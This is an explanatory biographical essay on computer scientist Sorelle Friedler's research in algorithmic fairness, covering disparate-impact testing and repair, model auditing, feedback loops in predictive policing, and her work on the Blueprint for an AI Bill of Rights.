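# Sorelle Friedler on algorithmic fairness and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

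## Friedler's path into algorithmic fairness and her first methods, to 2016

Sorelle Friedler is a computer scientist at Haverford College, near Philadelphia. She works on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions come to treat some groups worse than others and how to measure and reduce the difference. She co-wrote one of the field's early technical papers and helped found its main conference. From July 2021 to December 2022 she served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where she co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Her work is worth following in order mainly because she tried to state part of anti-discrimination law as a theorem and later helped draft federal policy on the subject.

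Friedler's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2004, a year of teaching middle-school mathematics, and a doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2010. Her thesis was *Geometric Algorithms for Objects in Motion*, and her papers from those years cover compressing and searching sensor data about moving objects. She then spent two years at Google, in search infrastructure and in X, the company's lab for long-shot projects. At X she worked on a plan to supply internet access from balloons, as she told Devoto (2016) in *Searching the Maze of Math*, but she preferred the autonomy of academic research. She joined Haverford in 2012 and now holds an endowed chair there. She has also been a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington policy research institute, since October 2024. Since August 2025 she has chaired the US Technology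 Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Her Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Sorelle Friedler*, lists all three posts as current.

Friedler told Devoto that she had long been personally interested in discrimination, which her thesis does not address, and that her research on it began by accident, over lunch with another researcher who shared the interest. She has worked with Suresh Venkatasubramanian, then at the University of Utah, and Carlos Scheidegger of the University of Arizona since her first fairness paper. Her curriculum vitae lists thirteen peer-reviewed papers with both of them between 2015 and 2023. Haverford teaches only undergraduates, so many of her other co-authors are students.

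### Classifiers, proxies and the four-fifths rule

A classifier is a program, trained on labeled examples, that sorts cases into classes. The lecture slides for Duke University's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) use pictures marked "cat" or "not cat". An employer might use old job applications, each marked "hired" or "not hired". Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the old labels as closely as possible, and the employer then uses it on new applicants. If past managers turned away qualified women, the labels record those rejections as correct answers, and a classifier that fits the labels well will also reject qualified women.

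Deleting the column for sex or race does not solve this. In redlining, the classic case, lenders left race out of their decisions but used the applicant's zip code, which in a segregated city largely reveals race and so acts as a proxy for it. Removing the zip code too would discard any legitimate information it held, and other columns may still be correlated with race. Sex and race are protected attributes, traits on which the law forbids discrimination.

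US law calls this kind of harm disparate impact, which occurs when a practice looks neutral but harms one protected group much more than another, whatever its intent. Intentional discrimination is called disparate treatment. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma, which had little to do with job performance and kept a disproportionate number of Black employees from promotion. The usual test, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains, is the four-fifths rule, under which a selection process has a disparate impact if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 67% and the process fails the test. The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which the Equal Employment Opportunity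 Commission (EEOC) planned to partly rescind in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

A bad ratio does not by itself make a practice illegal. The employer can argue that the practice is a business necessity. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal question for any screening device, automated or not, is whether it measures what the job requires, and she applies this test to AI hiring tools. The person complaining also has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. But if the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute allows the court to treat the whole process as one practice (*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) reprints the provision). That exception could matter a good deal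 for a trained classifier, since even its owner may be unable to separate its parts.

### Testing data for disparate impact

Friedler made her name in the field with *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), which started from the four-fifths rule. She and her coauthors asked whether someone could check for disparate impact without seeing the decision algorithm. Michael Feldman was a Haverford undergraduate; the other authors were John Moeller, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. They published the final version in 2015 at KDD, a large data-mining conference.

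In this setting, Alice, say an employer, runs an algorithm on a data set and claims not to use the protected attribute. Bob has to check whether she could be liable for disparate impact, and he has her data but not her algorithm. He tries to predict each person's group from the remaining data. If he cannot, no algorithm working from those data can systematically favor one group, because the data contain nothing that separates the groups.

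To make this exact, Feldman and colleagues measured how well Bob predicts using the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one group is much larger. If 90% of applicants are men, Bob can score 90% by guessing "man" every time. But that guess is wrong for 0% of the men and 100% of the women, so his balanced error rate is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

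The link to the four-fifths rule takes a few lines of algebra. Let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that Alice accepts and p the share of the advantaged group. Suppose Bob looks only at her decisions and guesses that everyone accepted belongs to the advantaged group and everyone rejected to the disadvantaged one. He is wrong about a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − p of the advantaged group, so

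balanced error = (β + 1 − p) / 2.

If Alice's decisions break the four-fifths rule, then β/p is at most 0.8, which means p is at least 1.25β. Putting that into the formula gives

balanced error ≤ (1 + β − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

With acceptance rates of 40% and 60%, β is 0.4 and the bound is 0.45. Bob's actual error is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.40, which is below the bound because the ratio of the two rates, 0.67, is well under the 0.8 that the rule requires. At rates of 40% and 50%, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the error equals the bound of 0.45.

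Bob uses the converse. If even the best possible predictor of group, using every column, has a balanced error above 1/2 − β/8, then no decision based on those columns can break the four-fifths rule while accepting a share β or more of the disadvantaged group, because that decision would itself be a better predictor. Bob therefore trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute, takes β from the data, and certifies the data set if the classifier's error is above the threshold. This clears a whole family of algorithms without Bob having to inspect them, so Alice can keep her trade secrets.

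Feldman and colleagues acknowledge most of the test's weak points. The proof assumes the best possible predictor, but Bob has only the one he trained, so his failure to predict group may reflect a poor classifier. They are optimistic about this problem because, as learning algorithms get better at picking up subtle proxies, Bob's test also becomes more sensitive. The bound is also weak when β is small. If Alice accepts 4% of the disadvantaged group, the threshold is 0.495, and distinguishing that from random guessing takes a lot of data. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group and hiring few of them.

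A failed test is less conclusive than a passed one. Feldman and colleagues prove that if group membership is predictable enough, some decision rule on those data would have a disparate impact, such as accepting exactly the people whom the predictor places in the advantaged group. Alice's own rule may be very different from that one, so a failed test doesn't show that her rule has a disparate impact.

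### Repairing the data, and what it costs

If the data fail, Alice can ask for a repaired version. The repair changes the columns that reveal a person's group, but not the outcomes to be predicted. For a column such as a test score, it ranks people within their own group, finds the median of the groups' scores at each rank (the midpoint if there are two groups), and gives that score to everyone at that rank. Every group then has the same distribution of scores, so the score no longer carries any information about group, and people keep their order within each group. The paper shows that this common distribution is the one that requires the least total movement of scores.

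They illustrate the repair with invented SAT scores, with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100 for women and a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50 for men. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above the mean for their gender, so both get a repaired score of 625.

Moving scores this far may reduce accuracy, so the repair can also be partial, set by a parameter λ that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). In the simpler of the two forms of partial repair, each score moves a fraction λ of the way to its repaired value. At λ = 0.5, the man in the example gets 562.5 and the woman gets 687.5.

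Feldman and colleagues ran the test and the repair on three data sets. The first held the results of the 118 firefighters whose promotion exam led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The second was a German credit data set of 1,000 people, split at age 25. The third was a census-based set of 48,842 people labeled by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. They made 21 versions of each data set, repaired to different degrees. The test performed well. Of the versions it certified, only some very close to the threshold fell below the 0.8 ratio, probably because of small errors in measuring β.

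All three data sets broke the four-fifths rule before repair and met it afterwards. Friedler and her co-authors measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error in predicting the original outcomes, so 50% is no better than chance. Full repair lowered usefulness from about 74% to 72% on the income data, and from about 72% to 50% on the German credit data. They suspected that the difference lay in the data, since rival methods showed the same decline. Repairing the income data for race and sex together lowered usefulness only slightly more than repairing for whichever of the two caused the larger loss alone, though the large size of the data set probably helped.

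They also reported better accuracy than earlier methods at any given level of fairness. Some of that lead came from their plain logistic regression, which beat the earlier work's baseline version even on unrepaired data. They thought the reason might be that they had weighted the classes equally. They also acknowledged a deeper problem with the accuracy figures, which measure agreement with past outcomes. If those outcomes were discriminatory, a repair should reduce that agreement, and with it the measured accuracy.

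The legal difficulty is harder to get around, because repairing a score requires knowing each person's group and treating the same raw score differently depending on it. The mathematician who blogs as mathbabe heard Friedler present the method in December 2014 and, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), praised it as "essentially affirmative action", a description that a court might view less favorably. In *Ricci*, a city had discarded a promotion exam because of its disparate impact, and the Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed. Feldman and colleagues wrote that any repair would have to address this circularity, and they did not claim to have resolved it. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) objects more broadly that computer scientists model an idealized version of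 the doctrine and ignore how judges apply it. It notes that courts have narrowed disparate impact over several decades, for instance by requiring plaintiffs to identify the specific practice at fault. The objection seems fair as far as it goes, since the 2015 paper formalizes the statistical first step of a disparate impact case but leaves out the employer's justification, which often decides the case.

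The repair also has a technical gap, because it treats one column at a time and combinations of columns can still reveal a person's group. For example, two test scores could each have the same distribution for men and women, but high scores on one test could tend to go with high scores on the other among men and with low scores among women. Together the scores would reveal a lot about a person's sex, although neither would alone, and the repair would leave them unchanged. Friedler and her co-authors conceded the general point a year later, in the paper that used the repair for a different purpose.

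### Auditing a model from the outside

Bob's test examines data, so it cannot establish what a particular model already in use does with them. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), by Adler, Falk and colleagues, again including Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, addresses that problem. The auditor can send cases to the model and see its outputs but cannot look inside or retrain it.

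The standard audit at the time scrambled one column at random and recorded how much the model's accuracy dropped. That measures direct influence, and in a redlining case it would clear the lender, whose model has no race column to scramble. Adler and colleagues wanted indirect influence, including whatever reaches the model through proxies. Their procedure reuses the repair:

1. Choose a feature, such as race.
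2. Adjust every other column until it no longer helps to predict that feature, changing it as little as possible.
3. Run the unchanged model on the altered data.
4. Take the fall in accuracy as the feature's influence.

The 2015 repair handled only ordered data, but the new version could also obscure unordered categories and measure the influence of any feature, protected or not. An auditor can also obscure a feature gradually and watch the accuracy decline, which is why the authors called the method gradient feature auditing.

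Friedler and her coauthors showed the difference with a synthetic test. They built 6,000 items in which feature A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. The row number also determined each item's class. A decision tree trained on these items used only A. An earlier auditing method scored B and C as having no influence, which is correct if influence means direct use by the tree. Under the new method, obscuring any one of the three features reduced accuracy to about 50%, because each contains the same information as the other two.

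On real data, the audit's results were mostly sensible. Three kinds of model predicted rearrest within three years for 38,624 prisoners released in 15 states in 1994, and all three relied most on prior arrests, age at release and time served. Sex was among the four least influential features in each. Another data set came from Friedler's second line of research, in which she and chemists at Haverford used machine learning on records of past experiments, including failed ones, to find new materials. The audit gave high rankings to some chemical properties that earlier work had already shown to matter, which provided something like an independent check. The exception was the German credit data, for which the ranking was jumbled. Friedler and her co-authors attributed this to the models' poor accuracy, because the audit has little to measure when a model has little accuracy to lose. They got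 a steadier ranking by measuring how often the model's answers changed, whether or not those answers had been right.

Adler and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the repair removes all of a feature's influence, because it works feature by feature. Any influence that remains does not show up as lost accuracy, so the audit can understate how much a model depends on race or sex. Although a high score is good evidence of dependence, a low score is therefore weaker evidence that there is none. The score also does not show who is disadvantaged by the dependence, which is what matters in disparate impact law.

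### Workshops, a conference and five principles

When Friedler presented the disparate impact work in 2014, the field had almost no meetings of its own. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) on December 12 of that year, alongside a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. According to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they were responding to a White House report on big data that had called for more technical expertise to stop discrimination. Friedler spoke at the first workshop, co-chaired the program committee in 2015 and 2016, and helped organize the workshops through 2017.

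The workshops grew into a conference, then named FAT*, which Friedler co-founded. It first met at New York University's law school in February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and, according to the organizers' announcement, over 450 people due to attend. Friedler co-chaired the program committee. One of the two best-paper awards went to a case study of a tool for screening child-maltreatment calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In FAT* (2018), she praised its combination of statistical assessment and social context as the kind of work the conference hoped to encourage. The 2015 paper, by contrast, had plenty of statistics but almost no social context. The conference joined the ACM in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 meeting, according to *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020).

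By then Friedler had already tried writing for people who build systems and do not read theorems. In July 2016 a working group of thirteen, with Venkatasubramanian and Barocas among them, drew up a short set of guidelines. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues (2016), in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, start from the premise that a human is always responsible in the end, so that "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. They give five principles:

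- **Responsibility:** people harmed by a system have a visible way to seek redress, and a named person inside the organization has the job of putting things right.
- **Explainability:** the developer can explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms.
- **Accuracy:** the developer identifies and records sources of error and uncertainty.
- **Auditability:** outsiders can probe and review how the system behaves.
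- **Fairness:** decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects across demographic groups.

The social impact statement turns these into questions that a developer answers at the design stage, before launch and after launch. The developer publishes the statement when the system goes live. For example, the developer should check a random sample of the data by hand and publish the error rate, calculate error rates separately for different groups, write terms of service that let researchers run automated audits, and plan for when active development ends. The fairness section first recommends talking to people who know the social setting in which the system will operate, and then recommends a "fairness-aware" algorithm of the kind Friedler had been building.

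## Why technical fixes for fairness fall short: her research from 2016 to 2021

The repair in the 2015 paper gave men and women the same distribution of test scores. That makes sense if the gap came from a flaw in the test, or if the employer should ignore the gap. But if the gap reflected a real difference in something the job requires, the repair would discard useful information. Over the next five years, Friedler and her co-authors examined such assumptions and found that fairness methods can fail when the data or the people using the methods do not fit the assumptions.

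### Two worldviews

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian describe a decision using three "spaces", each a set of people or outcomes with a measure of the distance between any two. *Communications of the ACM* published a version of the paper in 2021.

- The construct space holds the qualities that the decision-maker cares about, such as a college applicant's readiness. Nobody can observe these directly.
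- The observed space holds what the college can measure, such as test scores and grades.
- The decision space holds the outcomes, such as admission and rejection.

By their definition, a decision process is fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar outcomes. But an algorithm has access only to the observed space, so nobody can tell whether it is fair without assuming something about how the measurements relate to the qualities behind them.

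Friedler and colleagues give two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", distances between people in the observed space match those in the construct space, apart from a small error. Under "we're all equal", every group has nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so a gap between groups in the data comes from the measurement. They cite research that found SAT verbal questions worked differently for African-American test-takers. "We're all equal" also has a moral reading, in which groups do differ by the time they apply, but for reasons outside their control, such as poor schools. On this reading, the college should decide as if the groups were the same. The mathematics is the same on both readings.

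Suppose a college has applicants from two groups, and group B's scores have the same spread as group A's but average 100 points lower. Ana, from group A, scored 1240, and Ben, from group B, scored 1160. A single cutoff of 1200 admits Ana and rejects Ben. A rule that admits the same share of each group might set cutoffs of 1250 for group A and 1150 for group B, which would admit Ben and reject Ana. If the scores measure readiness accurately, Ana is better prepared and the separate cutoffs are unfair to her. If the groups are equally ready and the test understates group B's readiness, Ben's 1160 is equivalent to 1260 in group A, so he is better prepared and the single cutoff discriminates against him. The college can't tell from the scores which case it is in, because they would be the same in both.

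Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under "what you see is what you get", a method that treats people with similar data similarly is fair, because the measurement error and the method's own error simply add up. Under "we're all equal", a method that gives every group the same distribution of outcomes is non-discriminatory, meaning it does not shift groups relative to one another much more than it shifts people within them. Neither guarantee carries over to the other worldview. They sort earlier research by the worldview it assumes, usually without saying so, and put their own 2015 repair under "we're all equal". They also prove that no yes-or-no decision can strictly meet their definition of fairness, because two nearly identical applicants can always fall on opposite sides of a cutoff.

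A better-known impossibility theorem, by Alexandra Chouldechova and separately by Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors, concerns error rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, give Chouldechova's version, which holds for any group and any yes-or-no predictor:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

Here p is the share of the group who really have the predicted outcome, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose a predictor has a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups. If p is 50% in the first group and 30% in the second, the false positive rate has to be 20% in the first and about 9% in the second. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if p is the same in both or the predictor is perfect.

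This theorem assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, while the worldviews argument is about whether to assume that. The theorem is also less restrictive in practice than it sounds. Bell and colleagues found, by analysis and in experiments on five data sets, that many models come close to equality on all three measures even when p differs moderately between groups. But accepting small differences in error rates does not show whether the college's test is biased, so the worldviews problem remains.

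Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, reject the argument that the choice depends on a worldview. They hold that the trade-off between accurate predictions and similar outcomes for groups is a fact about the population. If groups differ, a good model trained on a representative sample will reproduce the difference, and removing it means altering the data to reflect "a false world". The best reply is that even a representative sample contains only records, which may not match the quality they are used to measure. For example, a representative sample of arrests can still mislead about crime. Poe and El Mestari do have a point, however, because "we're all equal" is an assumption, and a college that adopts it when its test is sound will make worse predictions. Their criticism does not undermine the request by Friedler and colleagues that designers state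 which assumption they are making.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Another problem with arrest records is that police discover crime only where they patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, a paper for the first FAT* conference, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The crimes they discover are added to the records and influence the next day's patrols. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated PredPol, a product then used in Los Angeles, on drug crime in Oakland. The simulated patrols kept returning to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

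To prove why this happens, Ensign and colleagues modeled a city with one officer and two districts as an urn of colored balls:

1. Put in one red ball for each recorded crime in district A and one black ball for each in district B.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to that district, and put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same color.

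The share of black balls is the system's estimate of district B's share of the crime. Ideally, this estimate would settle at the true share, so that a district with 60% of the crime got 60% of the patrols.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random split that depends on the starting records. If the rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes only to the district with the higher rate. Suppose a visit to A discovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, so B's true share is 11/21, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each district, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being black, for B, which is correct. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, the officer also visits B more often, and the chance that the next one is black rises to 54.8%. When 60% of the balls are black, it is 62.3%. New records favor B more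 than the old ones do because B's higher crime rate affects both how often the officer goes there and how often a visit discovers a crime.

Residents can report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so adding these reports weakens the loop, but it does not remove it. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the example above, the model's equations give B a long-run share of about 53.6%. This is close to the truth only because the two rates are similar and the model assumes that residents report crime at its true rate.

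The proposed correction discards some of the discoveries. After each discovery, the system draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the two draws differ in color. Suppose the urn has drifted to 90% black. Over 1,000 days at that level, the officer would visit B 900 times and discover 99 crimes, and visit A 100 times and discover 10. The system would keep 10% of B's discoveries and 90% of A's, leaving 9.9 and 9, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when they give less weight to the people they were more likely to sample.

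Ensign and colleagues tested this on the Oakland data. In one comparison, they paired the district with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen district that had 7. Estimates of drug use suggested that the first district should get 61% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn, using only discovered crimes, assigned it 100%, while the corrected urn settled near 61%. The method also worked on PredPol itself, because it only filters the input data. Over 300 simulated years, the corrected predictions fluctuated widely around the right ratio.

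The correction relies on the assumption that discovered and reported crimes both follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and by type of crime. They write that without that assumption, the runaway feedback remains and their solution might not work.

### Five traps

The urn model also leaves out how officers behave once they arrive and how the patrols affect residents. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian co-wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) with researchers in law and the social sciences. The paper argues that omissions like these are built into the way computer scientists work, because programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. But fairness, it argues, is a property of whole institutions such as courts and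 workplaces, and software is only one part of them. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it. The paper describes five traps that people fall into when they consider only the technology.

The framing trap is to model the software but not the people who act on it. Many courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whom to release before trial. Suppose the score recommends release for 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants. If a judge follows every recommendation for white defendants but overrules a quarter of the release recommendations for Black defendants, the judge releases 60% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants. The ratio of those release rates is 0.75, which would fail the four-fifths rule, although the score recommends release at the same rate for both groups.

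A designer falls into the portability trap by moving a tool to a setting it does not fit. The paper's example comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Similarly, an algorithm designed to be fair in hiring may rely on assumptions that are false in a courtroom.

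The formalism trap is replacing a contested idea with a formula. Selbst and colleagues use the 2015 paper as an example because its measure covers only the first step of a disparate impact case. A formula also cannot determine which errors matter most. An employer whose résumé screen wrongly passes someone conducts an extra interview, but a defendant wrongly scored as dangerous may stay in jail.

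New technology also changes the place it enters, and ignoring this is the ripple effect trap. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians drew the machines into an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the results. At sentencing, a score that measures only the risk of reoffending may lead judges to give less weight to rehabilitation, which nobody has quantified.

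The last is the solutionism trap, assuming that the answer must be a piece of technology. To keep fewer people in jail before trial, for example, a court could release people charged with nonviolent crimes by default, which needs no risk score. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest going through the traps in reverse order, so that a designer first asks whether to build anything.

The paper argues from cases, so it does not show how often fairness tools fail for these reasons. Since nobody can model an entire social setting, as the paper acknowledges, it recommends only that designers include at least one social element, such as the judge's decision, in what they test for fairness.

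### Comparing the methods

Someone who accepts a mathematical definition of fairness still has to choose a method for achieving it. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues built an open benchmark to compare such methods, because earlier papers had prepared their data differently and often reported only one or two measures. They tested four methods alongside ordinary classifiers: the 2015 repair, which changes the data, and three that change the learning algorithm. The five data sets were the firefighter exam, German credit and census income data from the earlier work, plus two sets on rearrest in Broward County, Florida. They split each data set at random ten times, each time training on two-thirds of the people and testing on the rest.

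No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every data set. The results also varied surprisingly from split to split, which, as far as the authors knew, nobody had reported before. For example, one method seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness by sex on the income data, but its fairness score varied so much that the authors hesitated to recommend it. The firefighter data cover only 118 people, so each test set has about 39, and swapping a few of them can change the ratio between groups. Accuracy also depended on how the data recorded race. Some versions of the 2015 repair were more accurate when the data divided people into "white" and "not white" than when they listed several groups.

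Friedler and colleagues found that the many measures of fairness fell into just two main clusters, one comparing how often each group gets the good outcome and the other comparing how accurate the predictions are for each group. They recommended reporting error rates by group plus one measure from the first cluster, and proposing new measures only if they behave differently from existing ones. This advice is useful, but two measures can rise and fall together while one shows a large gap between groups and the other a small one. They also found a clear trade-off between one form of calibration and the true positive rate, as expected from the impossibility theorem.

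*Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) extended the comparison by applying several methods in sequence. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) summarizes the results for 60 combinations on four data sets. Combining methods generally improved fairness and lowered accuracy, but adding another method did not always help. Some interventions also left particular groups worse off, especially the privileged group, and a measure of the gap between groups does not show this.

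### What chemists' choices leave out

Friedler's work in chemistry offers a cleaner test of how human choices distort data, because a chemist can go back and run the experiments that nobody chose. According to Haverford College, the work began because her office was next to those of two chemists, Alexander Norquist and Joshua Schrier, and they had lunch together. Norquist's notebooks recorded many failed attempts to grow crystals, and journals do not publish such failures. A model trained only on published successes has little chance of learning to recognize experiments that will fail.

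For a 2016 paper in *Nature*, the Dark Reactions Project team used these records to compile nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work. They described each reaction by almost 300 properties and trained a classifier to predict which would produce crystals, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. ChemistryViews reports that the team then tried reactions with 34 organic ingredients they had not tested before. Reactions the model recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those experienced chemists chose.

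But the notebooks still recorded only what chemists had thought worth trying. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) looked at 5,010 published crystal structures made with compounds called amines. Just 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. To find out whether the popular ones worked better, the team ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen conditions, using 55 amines of similar cost. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and from 21 of the 28 others (75%). That difference could easily be chance, so chemists had favored the popular amines out of habit rather than because they worked better.

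Jia and colleagues then trained one model on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones. On 110 new reactions with unfamiliar amines, the model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time and the model trained on random reactions 79%. The gap was wider for successful reactions, of which the first model identified 46% and the second 85%. When the two disagreed, the model trained on human choices always predicted failure, and it was wrong in 16 of the 23 cases.

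The comparison somewhat favors the random data, because the test reactions were random too. In further laboratory tests, the team tried reactions on which the models disagreed. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12. For six other amines, only the model trained on random data predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one of these reactions worked for each amine. Its main advantage was therefore that it found reactions the other model had ruled out.

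In *Rolling the dice again*, Schrier and Norquist add that random choice is better than relying on people, but is not the best way to build a data set. In *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, a more recent analysis of 66,000 automated experiments, Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues also treat bias as a drawback of having people design experiments. Hiring data has much the same problem, because an employer's records show how the people it hired performed but not how the people it rejected would have done.

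### Stereotypes, new settings and explanations

Friedler and her co-authors worked further on several of these problems in 2019 and 2020. *Fairness in Representation* gave two mathematical definitions of stereotyping and showed how stereotyped data can lead to unfair decisions later. *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML* addressed a version of the portability trap with two algorithms. Fairness Warnings identifies changes in the data that may make a fair model unfair, and Fair-MAML trains models that users can adapt to a new task with only a few examples.

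Two other papers dealt with explanations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* criticized a popular technique, based on game theory, that divides credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. It argued that the technique has mathematical problems that can't be solved without further assumptions, for instance about cause and effect, and that it does not give people the explanations they need. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* reported a study in which 1,000 people tried to work out a model's output by hand and to say how it would change if the input changed. Their accuracy fell as the number of calculation steps rose, and the results fit the common view that decision trees and logistic regression are easier to follow than neural networks.

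## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the federal rules that followed, 2021 to 2026

In July 2021 Friedler joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as Assistant Director for Data and Democracy. According to her curriculum vitae, she held the post until December 2022, and the transcript of a December 5 panel, Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), still lists her under that title. The panel discussed the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which OSTP had published on October 4.

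Alondra Nelson, Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer signed the post that launched the Blueprint. Nelson was OSTP's deputy director for science and society, and Fields-Meyer was that division's chief of staff. Friedler's longtime co-author Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that he had also worked on it during a 15-month appointment that ended in August 2022. OSTP consulted the public for a year. It co-hosted six panel discussions, formally requested information on biometrics and met companies, advocates and a group of high school students. Venkatasubramanian said the office also tried out draft ideas on federal agencies to see whether they made sense.

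### What the Blueprint covers

The Blueprint uses a two-part test to determine which systems it covers. A system must be automated, which includes almost any use of computation to make or aid decisions, and it must be one that could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities (in education, housing, credit or work, for example) or their access to critical resources such as healthcare and government benefits. The Blueprint therefore covers a simple scoring formula that sets a disabled person's hours of home care, but not a large neural network that suggests chess moves, which meets only the first condition.

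Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the office deliberately avoided defining AI. He said people call logistic regression AI when they want to sell it, but not when they would rather avoid talking about it. Friedler gave a related reason at Brookings, saying that technical choices change too quickly to base a rule on them. Someone applying the test still has to judge what counts as a meaningful effect, which became important once agencies had to judge their own systems.

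For systems that pass the test, the Blueprint has five principles:

- Systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate, and people should design and use them equitably.
- People should have privacy by default and control over data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human who can fix problems.

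Similar lists were common by then, including the one Friedler had helped write in 2016. Most of the document is a technical companion that gives, for each principle, examples of harm, the practices to expect, and cases in which someone already follows them. One example of harm is a policing algorithm that kept sending officers back to the same neighborhoods, the kind of feedback loop that Friedler and her co-authors had modeled with an urn.

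### A fraud detector under the expected practices

Another of the harms involves software that looked for fraud in unemployment insurance. It wrongly flagged people whose files had slight discrepancies, and they lost wages and tax returns with no chance to explain themselves to a person. The Blueprint lists fraud detection among the systems it covers. An agency that wanted to use such a detector and followed the companion would go through roughly these steps:

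1. Consult claimants, caseworkers and civil rights experts before building or buying the system, and reconsider the plan in light of their concerns.
2. Justify each piece of data, and check that the label "fraud" in old records really means fraud. Track any data that come from the system's own earlier flags, since these can create a feedback loop.
3. Test the detector in realistic conditions, together with the staff who will review its flags, and compare the results with the existing process. One possible outcome has to be not using it.
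4. Look for proxies for race, sex and other protected attributes, measure results and errors by group, and reduce the disparities or reconsider the system.
5. Tell claimants that the system is in use, and give an explanation with each decision or soon afterwards. The agency may simplify explanations that would help people commit fraud.
6. Provide human review. For systems that can withhold wages, review should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs.
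7. Keep monitoring accuracy, publish reports and let outside evaluators examine the system.

An example with invented numbers shows why the timing in step 6 matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the honest claims. Of the 585 people flagged, 495 (85%) are honest. If the agency seizes money before hearing appeals, most of the people it penalizes have done nothing wrong.

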